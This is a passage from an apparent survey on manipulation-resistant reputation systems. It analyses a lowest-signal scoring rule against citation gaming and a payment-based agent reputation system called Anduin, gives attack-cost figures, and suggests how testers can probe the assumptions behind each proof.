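The limit holds whenever the designer could weight the signals so that no gaming action raises the weighted average by more than it costs. The attacker's score is his lowest signal, which is never above the weighted average. After subtracting his costs, he therefore ends with at most the weighted average of his honest signals, which is no higher than the best of them. Without gaming, he would have scored the worst of them, so he gains at most the difference between the two. If no such weighting exists, a standard theorem about linear inequalities shows that some mix of gaming actions raises every signal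 by more than the mix costs.

Suppose an author has 60 points for citations and 40 for support from other fields, so his score is 40. One unit of a citation ring uses up 1 point, raises his citations by 10 and lowers his outside support by 4, because the ring's citations all come from his own field. One unit of bought endorsements raises his outside support by 6.

- **Endorsements cost 1 point per unit.** One unit of the ring and two of endorsements cost 3 points and raise the signals by 10 and 8. He can keep buying this mix at a profit.
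- **Endorsements cost 4 points per unit.** It pays him to raise his outside support to 60, for a net gain of 6.7 points. Beyond that he has to raise both signals, which costs slightly more than it brings. The theorem's limit is 20.

An author with 50 points on both signals would gain nothing in the second case. The temptation to cheat is greatest for people who score low on a signal that is easy to inflate. Prost found that in his own system this applied most to newcomers and, to a lesser extent, to researchers in narrow fields, whether honest or not.

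A weighted average can also prevent gaming, but only if the designer picks suitable weights, which requires knowing all the effects and costs. Using the lowest signal as the score works without that knowledge, as long as suitable weights exist. A designer can check whether they do by estimating a range for each effect and looking for weights that work when every effect is at the top of its range. Those weights also work for all other values within the ranges.

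#### What the model leaves out

The theorem assumes that gaming has linear effects, so that ten times as much gaming has ten times the effect. Real signals level off, and some change abruptly at a threshold. Prost has a version for nonlinear signals, but it covers only small changes near the honest profile. A new gaming technique can turn the bounded case into the unbounded one. And because the signals are percentiles, an author can rise by damaging a rival's record, which the model doesn't include.

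Using the minimum also makes scores less accurate for honest people, as it did in Prost's simulations. He notes that random errors pull down the lowest of several signals, especially when there are many signals and little data. If an author's five signals varied independently and evenly over the whole scale, their average would be around the 50th percentile but the lowest around the 17th. Two equally good authors could get quite different scores because one was unlucky on a single signal.

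The rule also makes automated tests harder to interpret. When an attacker's signals are balanced, raising only one of them brings no reward, so an attacker who learns by trial and error can't tell that he is making progress. The tester's search has the same problem, so it should be rewarded for each signal it inflates. Otherwise it may miss a mix of signals that a deliberate attacker could work out.

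### Reputation from payments

Software agents that buy services from each other seldom leave ratings, but their blockchain payments are public. Ramji and colleagues used such payments to build Anduin. They collected 66 million payments from 157 days in 2026, worth $6.1 million in total, with a median payment of one cent.

For each buyer, Anduin starts from the providers that the buyer has already paid. It then finds those providers' other buyers, called co-users, and rates the other providers that the co-users have paid. Each payment relationship has a capacity equal to the amount paid, and the basic rating is the maximum flow from the buyer through a known provider and a co-user to the new provider.

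Suppose a buyer has paid provider P 4 dollars. One co-user has paid 8 dollars to P and 8 to a new provider, and another has paid 1 dollar to each. The three versions of the rating give different results:

- **Max flow** gives the new provider 4, because everything has to pass through the buyer's own 4 dollars.
- **The summed rating** lets each co-user use the 4 dollars separately. The first contributes 4 and the second 1, for a total of 5.
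- **The amplified rating** multiplies the buyer's 4 dollars by the number of co-users who have paid both providers and lets them share the result. The capacity is now 8, and so is the rating.

The relaxed versions exist because max flow produces too many ties. Several new providers tied under it for 78% of the buyers tested.

#### The proved limit

Ramji and colleagues prove, for all three versions, that an attacker who pays $m$ dollars to providers he doesn't own can't get a rating above $m$, however many accounts he opens. Every route to his provider runs through his own accounts, and the capacity into those accounts is what they paid to providers that the buyer knows. He can pay himself any amount almost for free, but those payments lie further along the route and don't add capacity into his accounts. Under max flow, his rating also can't exceed what the buyer has spent.

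The proof assumes that the attacker owns none of the buyer's known providers and that no honest buyer has paid the provider he promotes. Ramji and colleagues argue that a payment from an honest buyer would reflect genuine service. But an attacker can provide genuine service for a while and then cheat. If honest co-users have paid him $h$ dollars, the same reasoning gives a limit of $m+h$, and he earns the $h$ dollars instead of spending them. Payments from buyers he has cheated also count toward $h$, because the payment record contains no complaints.

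A known provider could also secretly refund the attacker's payments in return for a fee. The attacker's accounts would then earn their rating at a fraction of the cost in the theorem.

The limit applies to a rating and doesn't directly give the price of a rank. If the best honest provider has a rating of 2 dollars for some buyer, the attacker needs a rating only slightly above 2 dollars to come first. One payment to a popular provider also raises the attacker's rating for many of that provider's customers at once.

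#### What manipulation cost in the tests

Ramji and colleagues estimated the price of a rank by adding an attacker's provider to the real payment data and calculating the least the attacker would have to spend. They used 813 buyers who had spent 41,331 dollars altogether and who each later paid a provider that was new to them. They measured accuracy by how often each rule ranked that new provider first.

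The table compares Anduin with three simple rules. Collaborative filtering counts the co-users who have paid a provider, total customers counts everyone who has, and co-user spending adds up what the co-users paid. The costs are for reaching the given rank with all 813 buyers.

| Rule | Ranked the buyer's next choice first | Cost of first place | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
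| Co-user spending | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin, max flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Anduin, summed | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Anduin, amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The amplified rating was about as accurate as collaborative filtering, since the gap of 0.4 percentage points is only three or four buyers. First place cost 23 times as much under the amplified rating, or 20% of what the buyers had spent. A place in the top 25 cost 11 times as much.

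An attacker who wants only one large customer pays much less. Ranking first for the biggest buyer, which had spent $12,612, cost $291 under the amplified rating, compared with $1.86 under collaborative filtering. One good order might still cover the $291.

Ramji and colleagues also report a higher accuracy of 23.6% for the amplified rating, but this figure and the 20% cost come from different versions of the rating. The higher accuracy requires replacing each amount with its logarithm, which would probably make manipulation cheaper. An honest co-user's 100 dollars then count for at most 4.6, and an attacker can match that under the summed rating with 100 accounts that pay 5 cents each, for a total of 5 dollars plus fees.

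The accuracy figures measure how well a rule predicts a buyer's next choice, which may have little to do with whether the service was good. They also come from an unusual group, the 3,656 buyers (out of 136,646 in the period used for the ratings) who bought anything in the following 30 days.

### Searching for attacks outside the proof

A tester can begin by searching for attacks within the proof's model. An attack there that gains more than the bound points to a mistake in the proof or the code. Staab and Engel's claim about equilibria shows that published theorems can be wrong.

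The next step is to relax one assumption at a time and repeat the search. The faster the attacker's gain rises above the old bound, the more the proof depends on that assumption.

| Proof | What it takes for granted | What to allow in the search |
|---|---|---|
| Max flow | Only the score of each single account matters | Many accounts, with the attacker rewarded for their combined profit |
| Influence limiter | Verdicts arrive before the next rating | Random delays, and a free choice of when to strike |
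| Maximal attacker | The model includes every possible action | The site's real interface, including free text |
| Least informative ratings | Buyers make the best use of reports | Attacks on the formula the site actually uses |
| Lowest signal | Effects are linear and the list of actions is complete | Large amounts of gaming, new actions and attacks on rivals |
| Anduin | The attacker has no honest customers and gets no money back | Good service followed by cheating, and refunds from known providers |

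The evolutionary search that Prost plans could do part of this work for the lowest-signal rule, because it looks for damaging mixes without relying on linear effects.

Designers can sometimes change the mechanism so that the bound holds without the assumption. In the influence limiter, the system could set aside the reputation a rater uses on an item and let him use only the rest on other items until the verdict arrives. The original bound would then hold however late the verdicts came, but honest raters could influence only a few items at a time while they waited.
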